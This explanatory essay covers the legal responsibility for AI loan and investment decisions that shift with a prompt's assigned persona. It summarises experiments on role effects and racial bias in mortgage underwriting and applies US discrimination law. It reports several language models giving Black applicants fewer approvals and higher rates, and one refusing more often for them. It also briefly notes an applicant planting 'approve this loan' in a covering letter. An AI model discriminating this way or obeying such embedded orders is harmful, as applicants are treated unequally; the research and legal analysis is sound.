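# Legal responsibility for AI decisions that change with the system's assigned role

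## What does it mean to give an AI decision-maker a role?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Businesses can buy access to one and use it for work that used to need a trained employee, such as assessing a loan application, ranking job candidates or judging a company's prospects from its annual report. When a business sends the model a loan application, it usually adds instructions that include a line about who the model should be, such as "You are a cautious risk manager" or "You are a friendly sales adviser". This line is an assigned role, which researchers also call a persona. If the role changes, the same model may judge the same application differently.

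A hypothetical bank uses one language model for all its consumer loans. For each applicant, the bank's software sends the model a file with income, debts, repayment history and the amount requested. The model recommends approving or refusing the loan and gives a few lines of reasons, and the bank follows the recommendation unless an employee steps in. The bank can give the model a role by telling it that it is "a cautious risk manager" or "a loan officer who helps customers borrow". Both jobs exist in real banks. Neither description mentions race, sex or age, and an employee could swap one for the other in a few seconds.

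### What the model receives

Unless the bank has paid for extra training, the model receives everything specific to the bank or the applicant as text at the moment of the decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labelled with its source: the model's maker, the business that built the application, the user, another program, or the model's own earlier replies. Software cuts the messages into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model. OpenAI calls the source label a "role", which is different from an assigned role, meaning whose outlook the model should adopt.

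The system prompt is the standing text that comes before each exchange. As *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains, developers or deployers usually write it, and it lasts for the whole conversation and takes precedence over what the user types. Users mostly cannot see it, and many companies instruct their models to keep it secret. The bank's sentence about the risk manager counts as an order, but the case file has less authority. OpenAI wants its models to treat quoted documents as information and ignore any orders inside them, so an applicant who writes "approve this loan" in a covering letter should gain nothing by it.

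*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) prints a complete input from its experiments on company filings, and the bank's input would look much the same. It starts with a fixed system prompt that describes the task. The role comes next, for instance "You are a risk manager assessing the disclosure for hazards", with an instruction to concentrate on tail risks and ambiguity. The rest of the input gives the company's name, the filing's type and date, extracts from the filing, and the format for the answer. In these inputs the role was in the user message and the system prompt never changed, so a search of system prompts alone would have missed the role.

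Another line can contain a user profile, which gives the model facts about the person it serves. One profile that Asaad and colleagues used describes a user who "prioritises capital preservation" and dislikes volatile shares. The wording of a role and a profile differs only slightly ("you are" or "the user is"), but a role instructs the model to adopt an outlook, while a profile describes the user's.

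Configuration means everything around the model that a business can set and that can change the output: the system prompt, the assigned role, the documents that software retrieves for the case, the model version, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the answer. These parts can interact. If the software includes the role in its query when it searches a long file, a model assigned the role of risk manager may receive different passages from one assigned the role of salesperson. Asaad and colleagues therefore ran one set of trials in which every role received identical passages.

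The role is often a very small part of a system prompt. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, gathered 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and used a simple automatic classifier to sort the text by function. It assigned 58 per cent of the words to tools and procedures and about 3 per cent to the assistant's identity. These percentages are rough, because most of the prompts had leaked or were enthusiasts' reconstructions, and the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a spot check. Roles are nevertheless very common. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the 1,309 prompts collected by Neumann and colleagues contain role or identity instructions. A role may take up only one line among thousands of words, but Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for the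 company's business customers, advises that "even a single sentence makes a difference".

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that system prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of values. Lawyers should probably treat them the same way, as settings that somebody chose and can change. Changing them takes no engineering. Neumann and colleagues trace a week of edits that xAI made to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in July 2025. On the 9th, the company deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the 12th, it added a similar one. On the 15th, it added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of xAI or Elon Musk. Our bank could likewise rewrite its AI loan officer's prompt between one applicant and the next.

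### Why the same model can reach another judgment

In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict a lawyer's letter or a salesman's pitch well, it has to learn patterns in what such people notice and how they weigh it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this as an ability to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant", which becomes the default character.

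On this account, a role is a condition in the statistical sense. The model computes which continuations are probable given all the text so far. Once that text includes "You are a cautious risk manager", the probable continuations shift towards what a cautious risk manager would write, perhaps emphasising a missed payment and giving little weight to a recent pay rise. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, do not change. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but the legal questions do not depend on its details, because they arise whenever the same model can reach different decisions on the same file.

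An earlier Anthropic guide to role prompting compares two of the model Claude's responses to a software licence. Asked to analyse the licence for risks, Claude calls the agreement standard. Addressed as the General Counsel of a large technology company, it objects to the same clauses and advises, "Do not sign this agreement." The answers also differ on who will own the customer's modifications to the software. In the second request, Claude was also told that the software was for core data infrastructure, so the differences cannot be attributed to the role alone.

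A refusal written under the risk-manager role will probably read like any other refusal, not like play-acting. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Along the main line of variation, bards and ghosts lay at one end, while analysts, evaluators and consultants lay at the other, close to the default Assistant. A model in a role like analyst would typically still describe itself as an AI.

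The wording of a role is also a poor guide to its effect. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, who studied occupations such as mergers lawyer and law professor, stress that a prompt is only an input and that its effect shows in the model's outputs or activations. They note that prompted roles fade over long conversations, which matters more for an AI adviser that talks with a customer all afternoon than for a loan decision made in one exchange. A business can also instil a role without a prompt, through further training or by adjusting the activations directly, and then there is no written instruction to find.

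### Occupations, goals and identities

An occupational role names a job, such as loan officer, credit analyst or recruiter. The model then draws on whatever it has absorbed about how people in that job think, which the person who wrote the prompt may never have spelled out. The credit analyst role in the experiments by Asaad and colleagues came with a list of things to focus on, such as debt levels and the chance that credit quality would worsen. When the prompt gives only a job title, the focus depends entirely on the model.

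A goal-laden role gives the model an objective. "Maximise sales" is the plainest example. Asaad and colleagues used a gentler one, an investor who only buys shares, with the instruction to "Lean toward identifying upside drivers". Because the prompt explicitly favours the upside, the business that wrote it will struggle to argue that the resulting optimism was accidental.

A demographic role tells the model to answer as a person of a given sex, age or origin. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four Chinese models roles that included "Female Businesspersons" and found that refusals to answer differed with the role's gender. A lender has little reason to assign such a role, and if it did, the role would specify the sex of the imaginary decision-maker, not the applicant's. Discrimination law fits this case awkwardly because it focuses on how the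 person affected by a decision is treated.

Real prompts mix these kinds. "A loan officer who helps customers borrow" names a job and adds a goal, and describing a risk manager as "cautious" has a similar effect.

### What counts as a role effect

A role effect is the change in a decision when only the assigned role changes. Write *x* for the applicant's file, *c* for the rest of the configuration, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two roles. The role effect on that file is then

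$$P(\text{approve} \mid x, r_1, c) - P(\text{approve} \mid x, r_2, c)$$

The definition uses probabilities because a model can give different answers to identical inputs. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn; at zero, the software always takes the most probable token. If the bank runs a file once with the model as risk manager and gets a refusal, then once with it as loan officer and gets an approval, the difference may be due to chance rather than the role. To deal with this, Asaad and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Liu and colleagues left it at one, collected three responses to every combination of role and question, and repeated some prompts ten times without letting the model see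 its earlier answers.

Tailoring can also be mistaken for a role effect. A good adviser, human or software, will suggest different loans to a customer who wants low monthly payments and one who wants to be out of debt quickly. But a customer's preference should not change how the adviser assesses her income. To separate tailoring from role effects, Asaad and colleagues asked for two scores on each filing: a neutral score, meant to depend only on the evidence, and a personalised score, which could follow the role or profile. Changes in the personalised score reflect what the customer asked for, but if the neutral score changes when only the role has changed, that is a role effect in the strict sense.

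None of this settles which answer is right, and Asaad and colleagues use the neutral analyst only as a point of comparison, without claiming that its scores are correct. Our bank may choose to be cautious, but giving the system a risk-manager role is different from raising the minimum credit score, even though the bank might object that both are lending policies. Anyone can check a file against a minimum score, but not against an instruction to be "cautious". That instruction might count against self-employed applicants far more than salaried ones, and the bank would learn this only by testing.

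### The people involved

The model developer trains the model and sells access to businesses that build applications on it. It also decides how much those customers can change, which tends to be a lot. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists tone, depth, format and even point of view among the things that users and "developers", its term for these business customers, can steer. A vendor may sell the bank a finished credit product built on the model, perhaps with a role already written into it. The bank is the deployer, the business that uses the system. The bank employee who edits the prompt may be a product manager who thinks of the task as copywriting.

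The customer is whoever the system serves or advises, and the person affected is whoever the decision is about. For a consumer loan, both are usually the applicant. In hiring they are different, because the recruitment software serves the employer but its decision affects the candidate. Neither is likely to know that the system has been given a role. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of a business's instructions and that the business and its users may have different goals.

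The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, uses its own terms for some of these parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. In the example, the vendor would ordinarily be the provider of the credit product and the bank its deployer, but it is harder to determine who is responsible for the choice of role.

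In American discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A bank that told its model to be stricter with women would be a clear case. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The closest European concept is indirect discrimination. A role effect is not automatically either of these, since the risk manager might refuse more men and more women equally. The relevant comparison for disparate impact is the group gap, which is the difference in outcomes between two protected groups under one configuration. Changing the role can widen this gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

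Most of the law that applies to the bank regulates decisions and the people who make them, and does not mention assigned roles. A court or regulator considering an assigned role has to fit it into an existing legal category, such as a lending criterion, a reason for refusal or a feature of a product's design.

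## How much do assigned roles change AI judgments?

Experiments show that assigned roles change AI judgments, sometimes from "buy" to "sell" on the same document. Such changes raise more legal questions than a change in the tone of a refusal would. The size of the change depends heavily on the model and the role. The most detailed experiment concerns company reports. There is less evidence on loans, and most of it measures how a model treats applicants of different races, without assigning the model any role.

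### Investor roles and company reports

Asaad and colleagues used twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to assess 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that large American companies filed between 2013 and 2024. Each model read every report as a neutral analyst and again in nine investor roles, including a short seller (who profits when a share price falls), a long-only investor (who only buys), a risk manager and a credit analyst. The neutral score ran from −1, very pessimistic, to +1, very optimistic, and the researchers stated explicitly in the system prompt that it must not depend on any role or user.

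The reports are long, so software cut each one into passages of about 400 tokens and gave the model the eight that best matched a search query. To separate a role's effect on this search from its effect on the reading, Asaad and colleagues used three conditions:

- With role-based search, the query contained the role's description, so the short seller and the long-only investor could receive different passages.
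- With shared passages, the software searched once, using a neutral query, and every role read the same eight passages.
- With a user profile, the model read those same passages as a neutral analyst, and the outlook appeared only as a description of the user. A "tail-risk-focused" user, for example, took the place of the short seller.

For each model and role, they then averaged the difference between the role's score and the neutral analyst's score on the same report. Call this average β<sub>search</sub> with role-based search and β<sub>shared</sub> with shared passages. In the user-profile condition, γ is the average change in the neutral score, and δ is the average change in the personalised score. The four measures are:

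$$\text{bias} = |\beta_{\text{search}}| \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{|\beta_{\text{shared}}|}{|\beta_{\text{search}}|}$$

$$\text{framing shrinkage} = 1 - \frac{|\gamma|}{|\beta_{\text{shared}}|} \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{|\gamma|}{|\gamma| + |\delta|}$$

Bias is the size of the role effect, regardless of direction. As a risk manager, for instance, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored reports 0.30 lower than it did as a neutral analyst. Retention is the share of the bias that remains when every role reads the same text. In this example the difference was then 0.27, a retention of about 90 per cent. Framing shrinkage is the share of the remaining bias that disappears when the outlook describes the user instead of the model. With the profile of a risk-averse user, the difference was 0.06, a shrinkage of 78 per cent. Leakage is zero if a profile changes only the personalised score, and 0.5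 if it changes both scores equally.

Averaged over the models, bias was 0.20, or a tenth of the full scale. Individual models ranged from 0.02 to 0.40, and larger ones were not reliably steadier. This average covers only four roles: the short seller, the risk manager, the long-only investor and an investor with environmental and social goals. Asaad and colleagues wrote matching user profiles for five roles, then left out the momentum trader because it barely moved the score. The credit analyst, the role most like a bank's, had no matching profile and is missing from the average. The results for four of the models, with role-based search, show why that matters:

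| Model | Short seller | Risk manager | Long-only investor | Credit analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.23 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.36 | −0.51 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.47 | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.30 |

The credit analyst role produced higher scores than the neutral analyst role in eleven of the twelve models, although its focus on debt might suggest lower ones. Perhaps this is because large listed companies rarely default, which gives a lender less to fear than a shareholder. Roles appear to have almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B on the headline average, yet the credit analyst role moved its score by 0.30. According to the paper's text, the risk manager role was more pessimistic in all twelve models, but the paper's own results show it was more optimistic in two small Gemma models. A bank that had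 tested one role on one model would therefore know little about the effects of other roles or on other models.

On average, 69 per cent of the effect remained when the models received identical passages in every role. For the short seller, the median was 89 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from how the models weighed the text, and a bank could not remove it just by controlling which documents the model receives.

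Asaad and colleagues examine the report on which the long-only investor and the short seller disagreed most, an October 2023 Coca-Cola filing. It disclosed $15.4 billion in cash and similar assets, and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion or more. With role-based search, the two scores were 1.20 apart, partly because the search retrieved the passage about cash for the long-only investor but not for the short seller. When both received identical passages, the long-only investor gave +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended selling, so the search accounted for more than half of the gap in this extreme case. When the researchers presented the outlooks as user profiles instead, the neutral scores all fell between +0.10 and +0.20, with a "hold" recommendation each time.

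User profiles reduced the effect in most other cases too. For the strongest pair, the short seller and the user worried about losses, the effect shrank by a median of 73 per cent (51 to 87 per cent across models). Some of this reduction may come from the wording, because the short seller's prompt gives an order ("Probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk") and the profile only describes someone. The separate personalised score does not explain the reduction, since profiles still had only 16 to 39 per cent of the roles' effect when the researchers varied the output format. Leakage averaged 0.19, so profiles still affected the neutral score. For a bank that wants to tailor its advice, these results favour describing the customer to a neutral assistant over telling the assistant to share the customer's outlook.

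Asaad and colleagues stress that a change in score does not make the score wrong, and they checked whether the scores contained useful information. Within each role, they compared the highest-scoring fifth of reports with the lowest-scoring fifth. Shares in the top group outperformed those in the bottom group by about 3 percentage points on average over the following year, though the difference was close to zero for the risk manager. Roles therefore shifted the general level of the scores, but most rankings kept some predictive value. A bank that approves every applicant above a fixed score would approve fewer people under a more pessimistic role. Approvals might change less if the bank instead funded the top-scoring 80 per cent, provided that both roles rank applicants in much the same order.

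The models' stated confidence was around 0.7 to 0.8 whatever their assigned role, so an employee checking the output would have had little warning.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to loans. Asaad and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1's median role effect on identical text was 0.14 for company filings, 0.11 for summaries of medical trials, 0.02 for government reports and 0.01 for court opinions. They attribute the differences to how much room each task leaves for interpretation. A self-employed applicant's uneven income leaves more room than a loan application that breaks a fixed debt limit, which leaves very little. The user's outlook also affected the model's neutral score two to four times as much for smaller companies as for larger ones, possibly because its training data contained less about them, and private borrowers are even more obscure.

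### Identities that have nothing to do with the task

In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested 23 roles that were irrelevant to the tasks and should have made no difference. The roles were defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. The researchers assigned them to three models working as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by issuing commands. The models did chores in a simulated home, shopped on a mock website, played a card game, operated a computer and queried databases. Before each task, the researchers used a short exchange to tell the model "From now on, you are", followed by the identity.

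The paper's headline figure is a fall in performance of up to 26.2 per cent. It comes from DeepSeek-V3, whose card game score dropped from 71.2 to 45.0 when assigned the identity "from Africa". The drop is 26.2 percentage points, or 37 per cent of the original score. Many other changes were small or were improvements. The same model beat its baseline in the card game as "White", and five of the six race and origin identities improved its household score. Results on the computer and database tasks usually changed by only 2 to 5 per cent.

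It is difficult to attribute all of this to the identities, because Cao and colleagues left the whole introductory exchange out of the baseline. Some of the change may come from having any introduction at all. That would fit the card-game results, where GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 did worse under all six race and origin identities. Cao and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars, and the household scores appear to rest on about fifty tasks, so a four-point change would be two tasks. The experiment does suggest that an irrelevant identity can disturb a model's work on a long task, but the 26-point change is extreme rather than typical. The experiment cannot show unequal treatment of applicants, because the identities were assigned to the model and nobody was applying for anything.

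### Whether the prompt produces the role it names

A bank that assigns a model the role of risk manager presumably wants a risk manager's judgment. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested how well two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, took on six occupations. A third model graded each answer from 0 to 3 for how clearly it expressed the occupation. With a role prompt, Qwen gave fully successful answers to 80.0 per cent of questions from the occupation's own field, but to only 25.6 per cent of questions from other fields. When the grader had to pick the occupation from a list of six, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time for questions from the occupation's field and 26.4 per cent for other questions, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance.

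The low figures are partly a result of the test, since a mergers lawyer has little reason to sound like one when answering a question about another field. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues calculated a "role vector" by subtracting the model's activations under its default prompt from those under the role prompt. Even on questions from other fields, these vectors pointed to the right occupation for all six roles in Qwen and five of six in Llama. A role can therefore leave a trace inside a model even when a reader would struggle to see it in the text. The experiment did not test whether that trace changes a decision.

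Reviewing loan files is a loan officer's usual work, so these results suggest that the bank's prompt would probably produce text recognisable as a loan officer's. But a model can sound like a loan officer without deciding like one, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not compare the models with real professionals. The grades are also somewhat uncertain. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs of answers near the top of the scale and agreed with the grading model on 78 per cent.

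Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, wrote a prompt giving a model the role of an "accountable professional" who asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, challenges false premises and changes position only for better evidence. When they tested these habits, the prompt improved some results, made little difference to others and made several worse. Telling the bank's model to be careful and accountable therefore does not guarantee more careful decisions.

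### Race in mortgage recommendations

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, studied mortgage applicants but gave the model no role. They took 1,000 real applications from the data that American mortgage lenders disclose by law and made six versions of each, varying only the stated race (Black or white) and the credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended approval or refusal and chose an interest rate. Because the versions were otherwise identical for both races, the researchers could attribute the average gap between Black and white applicants to the stated race.

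GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points. The gap was 13.3 points for applicants with credit scores of about 654. Black applicants' interest rates were also 0.35 percentage points higher on average.

Bowen and colleagues then repeated every request with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" added before each question. The approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell by 60 per cent, to 0.14 points. An alternative sentence telling the model to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the interest-rate gap. The plain instruction also lowered the rates offered to white applicants by about 0.11 points. One line of text thus changed the gap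 between groups while the model and the applications stayed the same. But that line explicitly addressed bias, unlike an assigned role such as "You are a cautious risk manager".

The gap varied widely among the study's eight models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87 per cent of both. The smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer. After up to ten attempts, it had answered for 99.6 per cent of white applicants but only 74.3 per cent of Black applicants. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants on average.

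These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Bowen and colleagues tried the no-bias instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo, so it may not work elsewhere. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of hiring, cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

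A real lender would not normally tell its model an applicant's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, a retitled version dated August 2025, therefore also tested names and cities that might suggest race. The gaps were much smaller, according to figures Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented at a conference. Names associated with Black applicants lowered approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Cities with many Black residents raised rates by 0.06 points and had no statistically significant effect on approvals.

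In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave an open-weight Google model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications and found no gap in its judgments based on applicants' names. They repeated their main tests on two other models. But they also had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, which turned up wordings that produced a significant gap against applicants with Black-associated names without openly asking for one. They were deliberately searching for harmful wording, and an ordinary change of role might never have such an effect. Still, a model that treats two groups equally under one prompt may not do so under another.

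These experiments do not show what lenders use. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to hand mortgage decisions to an off-the-shelf model with such a simple prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann add that language models usually perform worse than established credit models on tables of numbers. They think language models are more likely to be used to extract information from text, alongside those established models. In such a system, an assigned role might affect a summary of the applicant's circumstances, which might then affect a conventional credit score.

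### Role and group in the same experiment

To learn whether a role changes the group gap, researchers have to vary the role and the applicant's group together. Write *G*(*r*) for the approval rate of white applicants minus the approval rate of otherwise identical Black applicants when the model has role *r*. The quantity of interest is then

$$G(r_1) - G(r_2)$$

which is zero if changing the role affects both groups equally. No credit study published by the start of December 2026 appears to have measured it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses real mortgage applications, varies the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, and examines the reasons for refusal as well as the decisions. But the prompts it compares are attempts to reduce bias, not different occupations.

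Hiring research has come closer to answering the question but also leaves it open. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a model in the role of recruiter assesses candidates who differ only in gender or race. In other trials, the model is a job seeker whose gender or race the prompt specifies. Because switching roles also changes whose gender or race is at issue, comparing the two sets of trials cannot isolate the effect of the role. *Before a Human Reads the Name* observes that most hiring studies keep the role fixed. However, it mentions an experiment by Valkanova and Yordanov in which the recruiter role produced a decoy effect (adding an inferior option changes the choice between the others) and gender made that effect stronger.

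A joint experiment would also have to keep the form of the question constant. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) gives models the same résumés, credit files and emergency cases under different names, and asks for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. It concludes that the choice of test can matter about as much as the demographic differences the test is meant to detect.

A stricter role might widen the racial gap in approvals. Bowen and colleagues found larger racial gaps among weaker applications, and the model that approved the fewest people overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also had the widest approval gap. If a model assigned the role of a cautious risk manager treats more applications as doubtful, race may affect more of its decisions. But the role might instead lead the model to give more weight to repayment history and less to an applicant's name.

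## When is a role-dependent decision unlawful discrimination?

Discrimination law compares how different people are treated, such as a Black applicant and a white one. If a model rejects a loan application in one role but would approve it in another, that difference alone is not discrimination, because both results concern the same applicant. The law becomes relevant when the role harms one protected group more than another, or when a characteristic such as race or sex affects the decision itself.

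Suppose that 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to our hypothetical bank, which tries both roles on all 1,000 files. The helpful role approves everyone whom the cautious role approves, and some others too:

| Role | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious risk manager | 300 (60%) | 225 (45%) | 15 points | 0.75 |
| Helpful loan officer | 400 (80%) | 380 (76%) | 4 points | 0.95 |

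The ratio is group B's approval rate divided by group A's. Under the cautious role, 100 fewer applicants in group A and 155 fewer in group B get loans than under the helpful role. All 255 could complain that their loans depended on a line of text, but a discrimination claim has to rest on the difference between the groups. The gap between their approval rates is 11 percentage points wider under the cautious role. The 4-point gap under the helpful role may come from differences in income and debt, from the model's reaction to the groups, or from chance.

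### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which gave investigators a quick test for hiring decisions. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The system's ratio is 0.75 in the cautious role, which is below that threshold, and rises to 0.95 in the helpful role, which passes the test.

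The test is only a rule of thumb, even in employment law, and the federal lending statutes do not contain it. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference could still count if it was significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one might not count if it rested on few people. With 20 applicants in each group, the cautious role would approve 12 and 9, which again gives 0.75, but one more approval in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. Statisticians therefore also ask how likely chance is to produce the gap. A common measure divides the gap by its standard error:

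$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two groups' approval rates, *p* is the combined rate, and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of applicants. The Supreme Court suggested in the 1970s that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance a doubtful explanation. For the cautious role, *z* is about 4.7, while for the helpful role it is only 1.5. But if each group had 5,000 applicants, the helpful role's 4-point gap would give a *z* of 4.8, and the bank would pass the four-fifths test even though the gap was almost certainly not due to chance.

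The ratio also depends on the bank's overall approval rate. A 4-point gap gives a ratio of 0.95 when the approval rates are 80 and 76 per cent, but 0.60 when they are 10 and 6 per cent. The difference looks larger when refusals are compared, because the helpful role refuses 100 people in group A and 120 in group B, a refusal rate one-fifth higher. None of these figures adjusts for creditworthiness, and a bank's real applicants differ in many ways, unlike the matched ones in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues.

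### Roles that treat groups differently

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) is the main American statute on credit discrimination. It forbids lenders to discriminate against people because of their race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because they receive public assistance or exercise their rights under consumer-credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

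A bank that used the cautious role for Black applicants and the helpful role for white applicants would plainly commit disparate treatment, even if each role was reasonable by itself. A real bank is more likely to let software pick the role by postcode, application language or "customer segment". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the official text of a rule that took effect in July, still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. If the bank sent Spanish-language applications to the cautious role to lend to fewer Hispanic customers, it would break the law. If it did so because its Spanish-language service was new and it wanted to limit losses during a trial, applicants would need a different legal theory, even if the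 refusals were the same.

Letting employees choose the system's role case by case adds a further risk. According to the commentary to Regulation B, credit-scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but disparate treatment could occur where a lender combines such a system with individual discretion. A loan officer who switches to the helpful role for customers he likes is exercising such discretion, and the credit file may not show it.

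Some roles mention a protected trait outright. "You are a loan officer who knows that young women often leave work to have children" encourages the model to count an applicant's sex against her, and a court would probably need little evidence beyond the prompt to find discrimination. Telling the model to be generous to minority applicants would also treat people differently by race, and the CFPB's wording covers intentional advantages as well as disadvantages. The instruction to use no bias, which Bowen and colleagues added, is different because it favours no group.

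Regulation B has separate rules for age. A statistically validated scoring system may use age as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Any other system counts as "judgmental" and may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will last as long as the loan. A general-purpose language model with a one-line role is probably judgmental, since nobody derived it from a lender's repayment records. A role that made the model treat older borrowers less favorably in general would therefore be hard to defend.

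The difficult case is a neutral role under which the model's decisions depend on race. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex so that regulators can monitor their lending, and poorly designed software could pass those fields to the model with the rest of the file. The bank can remove the fields, but a name or an address may still suggest an applicant's race. Suppose a test changes only the names on the files, and applicants with names common among Black Americans do worse under the cautious role but not under the helpful one. Race, or something closely associated with it, is then affecting individual decisions even though the prompt never mentions race.

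### Whose intent counts?

American courts usually require proof of a discriminatory motive in a disparate-treatment case. The product manager who wrote "cautious" wanted fewer defaults and never thought about race. The model's developer may not know the bank exists. Courts have no established way to find a motive in software. On this reasoning, the claim fails because nobody intended to discriminate.

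An applicant could answer that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of race" describes how a lender reached its decision. If a different race would have produced a different answer, race was part of the basis. The bank also chose to let the model decide, and an employer is normally liable when a prejudiced supervisor dismisses someone, even if the directors knew nothing about it. The main weakness of this analogy is that the model lacks a motive that a court can attribute to the bank, as it could attribute the supervisor's to the employer. The question appears to be unsettled. It is also unclear how far a vendor's conduct matters, an issue that has reached the courts in the hiring case *Mobley v. Workday*.

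The applicant has a stronger case if the bank ran the name test, saw the result and kept the role anyway. The bank would cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans that overwhelmingly benefited men. The Court held that unconstitutional discrimination requires a government to have acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. But that preference depended on military service, which is neutral on its face, whereas the bank would knowingly be using a system that responds to race. The applicant could also cite the CFPB, which wrote, in explaining why ECOA's clause on punitive damages refers to intentional violations, that "even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior". A bank that keeps a prompt after seeing it mark down Black applicants would struggle to argue that its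 conduct was not at least reckless.

An intent requirement gives lenders a reason not to test, because a bank that never tests has no results to disregard. A court might also treat deliberate ignorance as reckless, but applicants would have to show that the bank chose not to find out.

### Disparate impact, step by step

A decision can violate disparate-impact law even if no one intended to discriminate. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the employer required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without finding that the company meant to discriminate.

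Until July 2026, the commentary to Regulation B applied the same idea to credit. A neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a way that had less disparate effects. The steps below still govern hiring cases, and broadly similar ones apply to mortgages.

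**Identifying the practice.** Applicants have to connect the disparity to a particular practice of the bank. They could challenge the whole lending system, the model or the role. Challenging the role has an advantage, because the bank can rerun the same files with only the role changed. In our example, the gap grows from 4 points under the helpful role to 15 under the cautious one. The bank could object that the helpful role is an arbitrary baseline. The gap might be 14 points with no role at all, in which case the cautious role would add only one point. Both sides would therefore want results from several prompts, including one without a role.

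A prompt that the model receives with every application is in one respect easier to challenge in court than human judgment, because it is a practice common to all the applicants. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, partly because thousands of managers had made the decisions at their own discretion.

The bank might also reply that employees review the refusals and restore the balance. This is a weak defence in employment law. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that balanced promotions at the end of a process did not excuse an earlier test that had excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates.

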